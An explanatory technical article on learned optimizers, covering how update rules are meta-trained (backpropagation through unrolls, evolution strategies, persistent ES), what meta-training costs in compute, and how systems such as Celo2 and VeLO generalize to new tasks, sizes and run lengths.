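# Learned optimizers: what they cost to train and how well they generalize

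## What a learned optimizer is and what is being tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program changes the weights a little at a time until the function can do a task such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The procedure that decides each change is the optimizer. People wrote almost every optimizer in common use by hand, but a learned optimizer comes from a computer search that runs candidate procedures on practice problems and shifts them toward whatever trains the networks best.

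Researchers had tried versions of learned optimizers since about 1990, and *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form that most later work follows. Learned optimizers also interest people outside engineering because of a comparison with evolution, a search that produced animals that learn. Some forecasts of AI rely on the idea that a computer search could likewise find a learning procedure once, which could then be reused in situations the search never covered. Learned optimizers let researchers test a small version of that idea by measurement.

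### Gradient descent and Adam

Training needs a score. The loss is a number that is large when the network's answers are bad and small when they are good. For each weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, and gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its own slope:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

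Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the gradient at that point, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which the person running the training chooses. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss can grow. In practice, the program computes the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, which makes the gradient noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

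Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the refinement that became a standard choice. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

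The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With the default settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$), the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. Multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the fraction unchanged, so the step size no longer depends on the scale of the loss. A weight moves by about $\alpha$ each step if its slope stays steady, but barely moves if the slope keeps flipping sign. Small steps are sensible in that case because the evidence about which way is down conflicts.

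### An update rule with parameters of its own

SGD and Adam are update rules, functions that turn gradients and other training statistics into changes to the weights. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) write SGD as a function $U(g; \alpha) = \alpha g$ with one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$. They then replace that function with a small neural network that has many parameters, $\phi$. The learned optimizer they describe took about 4,000 months of chip time to train. This setup involves two networks. The target network, which papers also call the optimizee, is the one somebody wants to train, and the other network is the learned optimizer that replaces Adam.

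The second network can be very small. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, built one with 197 parameters. For each weight of the target network it takes in 39 numbers, which draw on running averages of the gradient over three time spans and one of its square, and it gives out two: a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, write out how these set the change in the weight:

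$$\Delta w = -0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\, m}$$

The learned optimizer applies the same 197 parameters to each weight of the target network separately. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already worked weight by weight, because a single network that took in all the gradients at once would have needed an enormous number of parameters. This design also lets a learned optimizer run on a target network far larger than any it was trained on, though it may not perform well there.

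The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of the training run. Its 37,389-parameter network sets only how heavily each average counts, for up to 256 weights at a time.

### The two nested problems

A task consists of a network architecture with its starting weights, a source of data and a loss function. The inner loop is the ordinary training of one network on one task, with a given update rule:

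$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, s_t; \phi), \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, N-1$$

where $s_t$ is whatever the rule has stored from earlier steps, such as Adam's two averages. A run of this kind, carried out to score the rule, is an unroll, and $N$ is its length. The outer loop changes the rule itself. It looks for the $\phi$ with the lowest meta-loss, for example

$$\min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}\,\sim\,\mathcal{T}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell(w_t)\right]$$

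The objective is the loss $\ell$ averaged over a training run, then averaged again over many tasks drawn from the collection $\mathcal{T}$. Each run trains a fresh network with the current rule. Every $w_t$ depends on $\phi$, even though $\phi$ does not appear inside the brackets, because the rule made every step. Running the outer loop is called meta-training.

The meta-loss in *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) is the average loss over the run, as above. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues used only the loss at the end. This led to lower final losses, but progress could stall partway through a run, and in extreme cases the loss could rise for a while.

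### A toy outer loop

In the smallest possible case, the target network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$, where $a$ sets how steep the loss is. The update rule is plain gradient descent, and the outer loop can change only the learning rate $\alpha$. The slope of the loss is $aw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $(1 - \alpha a)$. There are two practice tasks, a gentle one with $a = 1$ and a steep one with $a = 4$. Both start at $w = 1$, where their losses are 0.5 and 2, and run for three steps. The meta-loss is the mean of the two final losses.

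| Learning rate | Final loss, gentle task | Final loss, steep task | Meta-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.266 | 0.093 | 0.180 |
| 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.0001 | 0.066 |
| 0.3 | 0.059 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 2.000 | 1.004 |

The outer loop selects a learning rate of 0.3 (a finer search would give about 0.34). The gentle task alone would do better with a higher rate, but at 0.5, $w$ bounces between 1 and -1 on the steep task and the loss never improves.

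On a task with $a = 8$, which was not among the practice tasks, the winning rate multiplies $w$ by $-1.4$ at each step, and the loss grows from 4 to about 30 in three steps. The best rate also depends on run length. For the two practice tasks, it is 0.26 with one-step runs and rises toward 0.4 as runs get longer, so an outer loop that scores only short runs picks a rate too low for long ones. Real networks present a similar problem. A learning rate that suits a narrow network may not suit a wide one, and Thérien and colleagues treat the transfer of learned optimizers to wider networks as closely related to that problem.

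In the tradeoffs paper, Metz and colleagues remark that choosing a learning rate like this is not formally different from training a learned optimizer. The practical difference is the number of parameters. Trying five values for one parameter takes five rounds of practice runs, but trying every combination of five values for each of 197 parameters would take more than $10^{137}$ rounds.

### Three kinds of transfer

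Meta-generalization is how well a learned rule works on training problems that weren't used in meta-training. A new problem can differ in task (data, architecture or objective), model size, or length of the training run. A rule can work well under one of these changes and fail under another.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained a rule on one small network that reads handwritten digits, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, in runs of 100 steps. The rule still beat hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates when they doubled the units to 40, added a second layer, or extended the run to 200 steps. It stopped working when they changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, from a smooth curve to the now common ReLU. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the rule also did badly on much longer runs, where the loss rose dramatically.

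Long runs remain difficult for learned optimizers. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that meta-training still favors short unrolls, which often leaves learned optimizers unable to compete with hand-designed ones. In one counterexample, Choi and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on 160-step runs, then used it to train a small language model for 100,000 steps. It reached a validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam, though they used Adam for the model's input and output layers.

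*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) covers all three kinds. It used 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train an update rule on four tasks, all of them classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. The rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any model used in meta-training, and was competitive with a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In another test it trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. The user still has to supply the learning rate, so the search does not set the parameter that failed to transfer in the toy case.

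No rule can transfer to every problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that in combinatorial optimization no algorithm beats a random strategy on average over all problems. A good rule has to exploit regularities that its practice tasks share with later tasks, so a "general" rule can only be one that works across the kinds of training problems people actually have.

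### The comparison with evolution, and what would count as success

In the biological comparison, evolution is the outer loop and one animal's lifetime of learning is an inner loop. Evolution searches for a genome, which is small next to the brain it helps to build. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the genome is too small to list every connection in the human cortex, so it must encode rules for wiring. Similarly, a learned optimizer uses a few hundred or a few thousand numbers to govern the training of millions or billions of weights. The match is loose, though. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning algorithms, and that brain structure present at birth lets animals learn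 so fast. A learned optimizer supplies no such structure, only a rule for changing the target network's weights, which typically start out random.

Writers on AI alignment use nearly the same words for something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about trained models that themselves pursue a goal, by searching for outputs that score well on an internal objective. It calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. The paper mentions systems that learn to tune gradient descent, but treats them as a different subject. People train a learned optimizer such as VeLO specifically to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer would arise without anyone asking for one, because searching helped with some other task.

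For the forecasting claim, success would be a learner that a search finds once, using a known amount of compute, and that then works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that the practice tasks already have good solutions by the end of meta-training, so the compute spent on it can be justified only by results on new tasks. Whether the learner works is judged against a human-designed optimizer, and the result can depend on how carefully that optimizer is tuned. Choi and colleagues ran Adam at its default settings, whereas Thérien and colleagues searched more than 500 AdamW configurations for each task, which makes beating their baseline much stronger evidence.

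Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes a search that works out how a learner operates from one that adjusts a few settings in a learner people wrote. He puts the meta-learning research he knew of in the second category. The toy case plainly belongs there too, but the 197-parameter network is harder to place. Its 197 values were learned, but people chose its 39 inputs, gave it Adam-style averages, and fixed the formula that turns its outputs into steps.

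## How the outer loop is trained and why it is expensive

The toy outer loop could try five values, but for an update rule with 197 parameters the outer loop needs a gradient, the slope of the meta-loss with respect to each parameter. Most of the compute in meta-training goes into estimating this gradient. Researchers have changed how they estimate it several times since 2016, usually because the existing method failed on longer training runs.

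### One outer step

In recent systems, the program picks a practice task, such as sorting small pictures of clothes, and gives a target network random starting weights. It then makes two altered copies of the update rule, one with a small random change added to its parameters and one with the same change subtracted. Each copy trains its own target network for some number of inner steps, and the program moves the rule's parameters a little toward the copy that gave lower losses. The program usually does this for several tasks at once and averages the results before changing the rule.

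The cost is a product of five numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{outer steps} \times \text{tasks per step} \times \text{perturbed copies} \times \text{inner steps} \times \text{cost of one inner step}$$

Training a single network involves only the last two factors. Learning the rule adds the other three, which multiply to 1.6 million for Celo2, one of the systems that needs the least compute. Extra chips can handle more tasks or copies at the same time, but they can't run the inner steps in parallel, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

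### Differentiating through a training run

Calculus offers a way to get the outer gradient without any altered copies. Each inner step is a formula, so a whole training run is one very long formula with the rule's parameters inside it. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradient, can work backwards through this formula from the final loss. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, wrote out the answer for the toy rule, plain gradient descent with a learning rate $\alpha$:

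$$\frac{d\,\ell(w_N)}{d\alpha} = -\,g_N \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left[\,\prod_{j=i+1}^{N-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\right] g_i$$

Each term of the sum gives the effect of a slightly higher learning rate at one step $i$, which would have moved the weights a little further against $g_i$. The product carries that shift through every later step, and $g_N$ converts it into a change in the final loss. $H_j$ is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes when each weight moves. The factor $(I-\alpha H_j)$ is the Jacobian of one inner step, which maps any small change in the weights before the step to the resulting change after it.

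A product of many such factors tends to become enormous or shrink to almost nothing. On the steep toy task, every factor is $1-4\alpha$. At a learning rate of 0.6, the factor is $-1.4$ and the derivative after 100 steps is about $10^{32}$. At 0.3, the factor is $-0.2$ and the derivative after 100 steps is about $10^{-136}$. A real network has both steep and gentle directions, so the product can explode along some while vanishing along others.

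Rescaling the gradient can fix its size, but in long runs the gradient also stops being useful. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping all the randomness fixed. The runs stayed close at first, then separated and ended in very different networks. As runs get longer, the meta-loss develops near-cliffs, and its exact slope at one point becomes a poor guide to its value a short distance away.

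Backpropagating through a training run requires its intermediate states, so memory use grows with the length of the run. For a language model with 124 million weights and a run of 19,000 steps, storing just the weights from every step would take more than 9 terabytes, although a program can store only some of them and recompute the rest.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided much of this by splitting each 100-step run into 20-step segments and backpropagating only within a segment. They also assumed that the target network's gradients do not depend on the rule's parameters. For plain gradient descent, that assumption replaces every factor $(I-\alpha H_j)$ with $I$. The product then can't explode, but the calculation omits the effect of an early step on later gradients.

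The 2016 method used a recurrent network with two layers of 20 units as its update rule. Such a network keeps a memory from one step to the next. Training a larger image network required two rules, one for the convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, and one for the ordinary layers. These rules trained that network faster than tuned hand-designed optimizers did, but the method was not tested on long training runs.

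### Short segments and the bias they cause

Truncation means splitting a run into segments. The weights carry over from one segment to the next, but the calculation treats the weights at the start of each segment as given. It therefore counts what the rule achieves within the segment but ignores how that affects the rest of the run. This error is called truncation bias, or short-horizon bias.

Metz and colleagues showed the effect of segment length by having the outer loop tune a single parameter, Adam's learning rate, for training a small digit-recognition network over 10,000 steps. The outer loop started at 0.001, close to the best value. With short segments, it lowered the rate, which made the meta-loss worse. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate, and the meta-loss improved.

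The first segments of a run pushed strongly toward a higher learning rate, but the many later ones pushed weakly toward a lower one. This is probably because the randomness of each batch makes the weights bounce around late in training. A lower rate reduces the bouncing and lowers the loss immediately, while the harm from slower progress appears only after the segment ends.

Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, also used truncated backpropagation but kept the second derivatives that the 2016 system dropped. They first confirmed that the 2016 rule failed with ReLU units, including on a convolutional network. Their main remedy was a more varied set of practice tasks, none of which was a neural network. These included two-dimensional test functions with awkward valleys, quadratic bowls, simple statistical classifiers, and versions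 of these with added noise or stretched scales. They also drew the length of each run at random, with most runs moderate and a few very long.

Meta-training took at least 40 million outer steps across 1,000 workers. Segments averaged 250 inner steps, so the total was at least 10 billion inner steps, though many of the problems were so small that each step took almost no compute.

The rule roughly matched tuned Adam on small image networks, although its meta-training included no problems of that kind. It also trained two large image-recognition networks, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, about as well as tuned optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After that it stopped making progress, and the loss of Inception V3 drifted to about 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

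This was real transfer, but human design contributed a lot to it. Wichrowska and colleagues gave the learned rule averages of the gradient over several time spans, Adam-style scaling and a separate output for step length, because similar features had worked in hand-designed optimizers. They then removed features one at a time and repeated the meta-training, and each removal worsened performance on a small digit-recognition network.

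### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the outer gradient without differentiating through the run. Despite the name, nothing has to reproduce or compete. The program draws a random change $\delta$ to the rule's parameters, carries out training with $\phi+\delta$ and with $\phi-\delta$, and compares the meta-losses $L$. With $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat G_{\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,\big[L(\phi+\delta_i)-L(\phi-\delta_i)\big]$$

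where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a change. The table for the toy outer loop contains an example. Starting from a learning rate of 0.2, a change of 0.1 in each direction gives meta-losses of 0.029 (at 0.3) and 0.180 (at 0.1). If $\sigma$ is also 0.1, this pair gives an estimate of about $-0.75$. The meta-loss falls as the rate rises, so the outer loop should raise the rate.

The exact slope at 0.2 is $-0.50$. The estimate differs because the paired points are far apart on the curve. In general, ES measures the slope of the meta-loss averaged over values near $\phi$, which helps when the meta-loss has almost vertical sections. ES also needs only the run's score, not a record of the run, so the score can be something without a useful derivative, such as the share of correct answers. Subtracting one paired score from the other removes much of the noise because it cancels whatever both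 runs have in common.

The ES gradient estimate is still very noisy, because a pair of runs gives only one number, the difference in loss along one random direction, while backpropagation gives a slope for every parameter of the rule. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, calculated that in the simplest case the variance of the estimate from one pair is $P+1$ times the squared length of the true gradient, where $P$ is the number of parameters in the rule.

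For a 197-parameter rule and eight pairs, the noise vector would be about five times as long as the gradient. Each outer step would then be mostly noise, so progress depends on averaging over thousands of steps. This is a strong reason to keep learned optimizers small.

In their 2018 system, Metz and colleagues combined backpropagation and ES estimates of the same blurred slope, giving more weight to whichever varied less. The variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES at the start of meta-training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher by the end. The combination let them lengthen the segments from 50 to 10,000 inner steps over 5,000 outer steps. When they fixed the segments at 10 or 100 steps, the rule trained poorly, and at 1,000 the results varied widely between attempts.

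The practice tasks in this system all used the same convolutional network, with about 20,000 weights, on different sets of ten ImageNet classes. At 128 pairs per outer step, training takes roughly 6 billion inner steps, not counting the backward passes. The learned rule beat Adam on most of 100 tasks with new classes, even though Metz and colleagues had searched more than 2,000 combinations of eight settings for Adam. The learned rule was faster in both actual time and number of steps.

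That baseline is demanding, but the tasks were close to the ones in meta-training. On networks with other shapes and sizes, the rule still reduced the loss but had mixed results against Adam. The meta-training was also repeated on networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network. The new rule beat Adam with a tuned learning rate in four of five attempts, but not Adam with all eight settings tuned.

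To address the narrow range of training tasks, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained a learned optimizer on thousands of tasks. They also gave it extra information, including the validation loss (the loss on data held back from training). Finally, they tested the trained optimizer in the outer loop, where it trained new learned optimizers from scratch.

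Earlier outer loops used hand-designed optimizers: Adam in 2016 and 2018, and RMSProp, a close relative, in 2017. Self-training showed that a learned rule could replace them, though people still chose the tasks, the inputs and the meta-loss. Metz and colleagues then trained VeLO with about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much compute as in 2020.

### Persistent evolution strategies

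Applying evolution strategies (ES) to complete training runs avoids truncation bias but allows only one update to the learned optimizer per run. Using short segments of a run allows many updates but reintroduces the bias. Vicol and colleagues introduced persistent evolution strategies (PES) to allow frequent updates without the bias.

To see how PES works, imagine that the rule has a separate set of parameters for each segment of a run, $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3$ and so on, all equal. The loss in segment 3 depends on $\phi_3$, but also on $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, because they shaped the weights segment 3 started from. The true outer gradient adds up all of these effects. ES on short segments measures only the effect of each segment's parameters on the loss in that same segment.

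PES recovers the missing effects by keeping a running total. Each copy of the rule keeps its own target network from segment to segment, gets a fresh random change at the start of each segment, and stores the sum $\xi$ of all its changes since the run began. After segment $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat G_t = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_{i,t}\,\big[L_t^{+,i}-L_t^{-,i}\big], \qquad \xi_{i,t} = \delta_{i,1}+\delta_{i,2}+\cdots+\delta_{i,t}$$

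where $L_t^{+,i}$ and $L_t^{-,i}$ are the losses of the two copies in pair $i$ during segment $t$. The formula is the ES formula with $\xi$ in place of $\delta$. It needs no terms for later changes, because a change in segment 4 cannot affect the loss in segment 3, so on average those terms come to zero.

A 2,000-step run split into 50-step segments has 40 segments. The parameters used in each segment can affect the loss in that segment and in every later one, which gives 820 effects in total. Truncated ES measures only the 40 effects within a single segment, while PES covers all 820.

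The table below applies the cost formulas from Vicol and colleagues to this run, assuming one pair of copies for the ES methods. A "state" is one full set of target-network weights plus whatever the rule has stored.

| Method | Inner steps per change to the rule | States in memory | Truncation bias | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, whole run | 2,000 forward, 2,000 backward | 2,000 | No | Gradients explode or vanish |
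| Backpropagation, segments | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 | Yes | Gradients explode if segments get long |
| ES, whole run | 4,000 | 2 | No | Noise; one change per run |
| ES, segments | 100 | 2 | Yes | Noise |
| PES | 100 | 2, plus running totals | No | Noise, which can grow with the number of segments |

Vicol and colleagues tested PES on a one-parameter problem where short segments give a gradient with the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps, while PES, using 1,000 copies to average out the noise, nearly matched an exact calculation. They then meta-trained a small learned optimizer on 1,000-step training runs of an image network, using segments of only four steps. PES reached lower meta-losses than truncated ES, and its results depended less on the learned optimizer's random starting values. This test used only one task, so it compares the estimators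 but doesn't show whether the learned optimizer transfers to new tasks.

The running total of random changes adds noise as it grows. When Vicol and colleagues divided a fixed text sequence into more and more segments, the variance fell at first, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. Adding a backpropagation estimate for the latest segment reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100, but the score then has to be differentiable again.

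The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the rule stays fixed during a run. In practice, the rule changes after every segment, so the target network's current weights partly result from older versions of it. Small outer steps limit the resulting error but slow meta-training.

Low-budget systems, including Celo2, now usually use PES. For VeLO, however, Metz and colleagues returned to ES on complete runs, partly because that made it easy to score only the final loss.

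### A worked budget

The published settings for Celo2 are detailed enough to work out the product. Moudgil and colleagues used 100,000 outer steps, eight parallel tasks, and PES segments of 50 inner steps. With one pair of copies per task, this gives

$$100{,}000 \times 8 \times 2 \times 50 = 80 \text{ million inner steps}$$

This is less than 1% of the count for the 2017 system, so the amount of search can't explain why Celo2 transfers better.

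The computation in one inner step can be estimated from the setup described by Huang and colleagues, who repeated Celo2's meta-training for comparison. Their target network has one hidden layer of 32 units and trains on batches of 64 images. Each input is a colour image of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 numbers, so the network has 6,506 weights. Computing a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per image, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Celo2's update rule is itself a small network that takes about 600 operations per weight. The last part of the step is orthogonalization, a procedure borrowed from the hand-designed optimizer Muon that evens out the strength of an update across the different directions of a weight matrix.

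| Part of one inner step | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the target network on 64 images | 2.5 million |
| Learned rule, applied to every weight | 4 million |
| Orthogonalization | 4.3 million |
| Total | 11 million |

Multiplying by 80 million gives about $9 \times 10^{14}$ operations for all of meta-training. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because two of the four datasets are black-and-white and need a smaller network.

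A modern GPU can do tens of trillions of operations per second, so at full speed this would take less than two minutes, but meta-training took 4.5 hours. The eight tasks and their copies run in parallel, but each one involves 5 million inner steps in sequence, at about 3 milliseconds per step. Huang and colleagues report that meta-training Celo2 took 5 hours and 11 minutes on an H100, a more powerful chip, and that the time depends mainly on the processor that issues the instructions and on moving data. GPU-hours are therefore a poor measure of how much arithmetic a small meta-training run involves.

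### What happens at a thousand times the size

If the target network had 6.5 million weights instead of 6,500, computing the gradient and applying the learned rule would each take a thousand times as many operations, and orthogonalization would grow by an even larger factor. The total would be at least $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Running time would at first grow by less than the number of operations, because the smaller network left the GPU nearly idle.

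Training on the same number of runs takes more compute when the runs are longer, whether the method is ES or PES. With ES on complete runs, making each run 1,000 times longer means each outer step takes 1,000 times as much compute. With PES, each outer step still covers 50 inner steps and takes the same compute, but the same number of outer steps covers far fewer runs. Moudgil and colleagues drew run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps, with an average of about 630, so their training covered roughly 63,000 runs by each copy in a pair. If every run were 1,000 times longer, it would cover 63, and covering 63,000 would take 100 million outer steps.

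| Setting, with about 63,000 paired runs | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Celo2 as published | $9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Target network 1,000 times larger | at least $9 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Runs 1,000 times longer | $9 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Both | at least $9 \times 10^{20}$ |

Even at Celo2's scale, half of the training runs are shorter than about 450 steps because of how their lengths are drawn, and every run begins with the same easy early phase. Huang and colleagues argue that repeating this phase wastes much of the computation once the rule has learned to handle it, so their method often restarts from saved points later in a run.

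In practice the two kinds of growth happen together, because larger networks need more data. Huang and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight language model on 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments). At six operations per weight per token, one such run takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as all of Celo2's meta-training. Using that model as the practice task for 63,000 paired runs would take more than $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, over 250 million times Celo2's total. Moudgil and colleagues used tiny practice images to keep meta-training fast.

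## What VeLO was and what it cost to train

In November 2022, a little over three years before Celo2, Metz and colleagues at Google released VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". They trained it on far more kinds of network, and with far more hardware, than Celo2 used. They wanted it to train almost any network without a learning rate or other setting to tune, and they hoped that scale would improve optimizers as it had improved language models. A year later, Rezk and colleagues described VeLO as the largest attempt so far to train a general-purpose optimizer.

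### A large network that sets up tiny ones

The 197-parameter rule from the group's tradeoffs paper takes little compute to run and can work very well on a single task, but Metz and colleagues found that such a small network couldn't perform well across many tasks. Enlarging the network soon adds a lot of compute, because it has to run once for each weight of the model being trained, at every training step.

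VeLO has two levels. The upper level works on tensors, which are blocks of weights such as the matrix connecting one layer to the next. A network with millions of weights may have only a few dozen tensors, so extra computation for each tensor adds little to the total. Each tensor gets its own copy of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, with 512 units. The lower level is a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, and it runs once for each weight.

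The LSTM sets the weights of the tiny network. VeLO stores a bank of possible settings, $B_1, B_2$ and so on, that the outer loop has learned. For tensor $l$, the LSTM gives out the amounts $c_{l,k}$ in which to mix them:

$$W_l \;\propto\; \sum_k c_{l,k}\, B_k$$

Two layers of the same target network can therefore have different update rules, and each rule can change during training. In the group's 2020 system, the upper level passed its results down as extra inputs. Those inputs slowed the lower network, which was also too small to use them well.

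The paper prints the change in a tensor's weights as

$$\Delta p = 0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\, c_{\text{lr}}}\; \lVert p \rVert_2$$

Here $d$ is the tiny network's output for each weight, $c_{\text{lr}}$ is a single number from the LSTM that scales the step for the whole tensor, and $\lVert p \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the tensor's current weights. Tensors with large weights therefore take larger steps. (The accompanying text also mentions a second output of the tiny network, $m$, which the printed formula leaves out.)

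Metz and colleagues compared this design with five others by meta-training all six on a small mixture of image tasks. The designs with an upper level reached a lower meta-loss than those without one, and VeLO's reached the lowest. One of the better designs was just a network that adjusted Adam's settings, so some of the gain seems to come from having two levels, a structure that people chose. The test covered only the tasks used for meta-training, so it didn't measure transfer to new ones.

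### What the rule takes in

Many of VeLO's inputs come from hand-designed optimizers. It keeps the same kinds of running average as the 197-parameter rule, with the gradient averaged over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. To save memory, it also keeps row-and-column summaries of the squared gradient, an idea from Adafactor. The tiny network uses these values weight by weight, while the LSTM gets summary statistics for its whole tensor.

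Unlike Adam, VeLO uses the value of the loss. It averages the loss over ten time spans, records the lowest value each average has reached, and compares them in pairs. The comparisons give numbers near $-1$ when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is rising. These numbers don't depend on the scale of the loss, so they work for both a small image classifier and a language model.

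VeLO also needs to know how much of the training run is left. The user states the total number of steps, $T$, at the start, and at step $t$ the program computes

$$\tanh\!\big(10\,(t/T - s)\big)$$

for nine values of $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each works like a soft switch that goes from $-1$ to 1 as the run passes the fraction $s$. Halfway through a run, the switch at 0.4 stands at 0.76 and the one at 0.6 at $-0.76$, while those further away are close to 1 or $-1$. Metz and colleagues chose these nine values without testing alternatives.

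The copies of the LSTM also share information. For each of 512 internal signals, the program takes the largest value across all tensors and adds it to every copy's inputs, so a problem in one layer can affect the steps in the others.

From these inputs, the outer loop produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. In the runs Metz and colleagues examined, the step size rose quickly at the start, fell, rose slowly for much of the run, and fell again near the end. Hand-designed schedules often include a warm-up and a final decay, but the team had not seen the slow rise before. VeLO could time the final decay only because its designers had included training progress among its inputs. Step sizes for different tensors could differ by a factor of a million.

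### One score for very different tasks

The outer loop scored only the final loss of complete runs, and it had to average its gradients across tasks. A loss of 2 may be terrible on one task and excellent on another, and tasks with large losses would dominate a simple average. Metz and colleagues therefore rescaled each task's outer gradient to length one before averaging, so that each task had the same influence regardless of the units of its loss.

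With this rescaling, the outer loop no longer minimizes a well-defined meta-loss, and noisy estimates can move the rule in a direction that makes average performance worse. The team had also tried putting the losses on a common scale by hand, but meta-training on them gave worse results.

### The practice tasks

No standard collection of training problems existed, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates them. It picks a family of networks, then draws the dataset, width, depth, batch size and other details at random.

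| Family | Job of the target network | Range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Classify images | 0 to 4 hidden layers, 8 to 128 units wide |
| Convolutional | Classify images | 0 to 3 layers, 4 to 64 units wide |
| Autoencoders, plain and variational | Compress and rebuild images | 0 to 4 hidden layers, up to 128 units wide |
| Residual networks | Classify images | Four stages of up to 10 blocks, base width 8 to 256 |
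| Vision Transformers | Classify images | 1 to 16 layers |
| Recurrent networks | Predict text | 8 to 256 units |
| Transformers | Predict text | 1 to 8 layers, up to 512 tokens at a time |
| Learned optimizers | Train small fully connected networks | Runs of 1 to 100 steps |

The images came from five collections, including ImageNet shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and the text came from Wikipedia and a news corpus. The program drew most sizes on a logarithmic scale, which favours small values, so half the fully connected networks have layers of about 32 units or fewer. Even the largest possible one has well under a million weights. Most families also vary the activation function, chosen from 11 options including sine and cosine, or how the starting weights are chosen.

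The program then altered many of the tasks using a technique called task augmentation. In about five cases out of seven, it multiplied the stored weights by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000 and divided by the same constant whenever the network used them. The network still computed the same outputs, but the optimizer got gradients on a different scale and had to take steps of a different size, which discouraged it from learning a rule that works only at the usual scale.

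Other alterations imitated imperfect training conditions:

- lower numerical precision, in 20% of tasks
- smaller batches, also in 20%
- gradients estimated by evolution strategies, in 8%
- gradients that arrive between one and eight steps late, in 5%

### Why most tasks were small

The running times of the generated tasks varied by up to four orders of magnitude, and a few slow ones could have used up most of the hardware. The program therefore drew a time limit for each task and rejected candidates that would exceed it. The limit was 20 microseconds per step with probability 0.65, and 100 microseconds, 400 microseconds or one millisecond with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. (These add up to 1.10, so the true shares must differ a little.)

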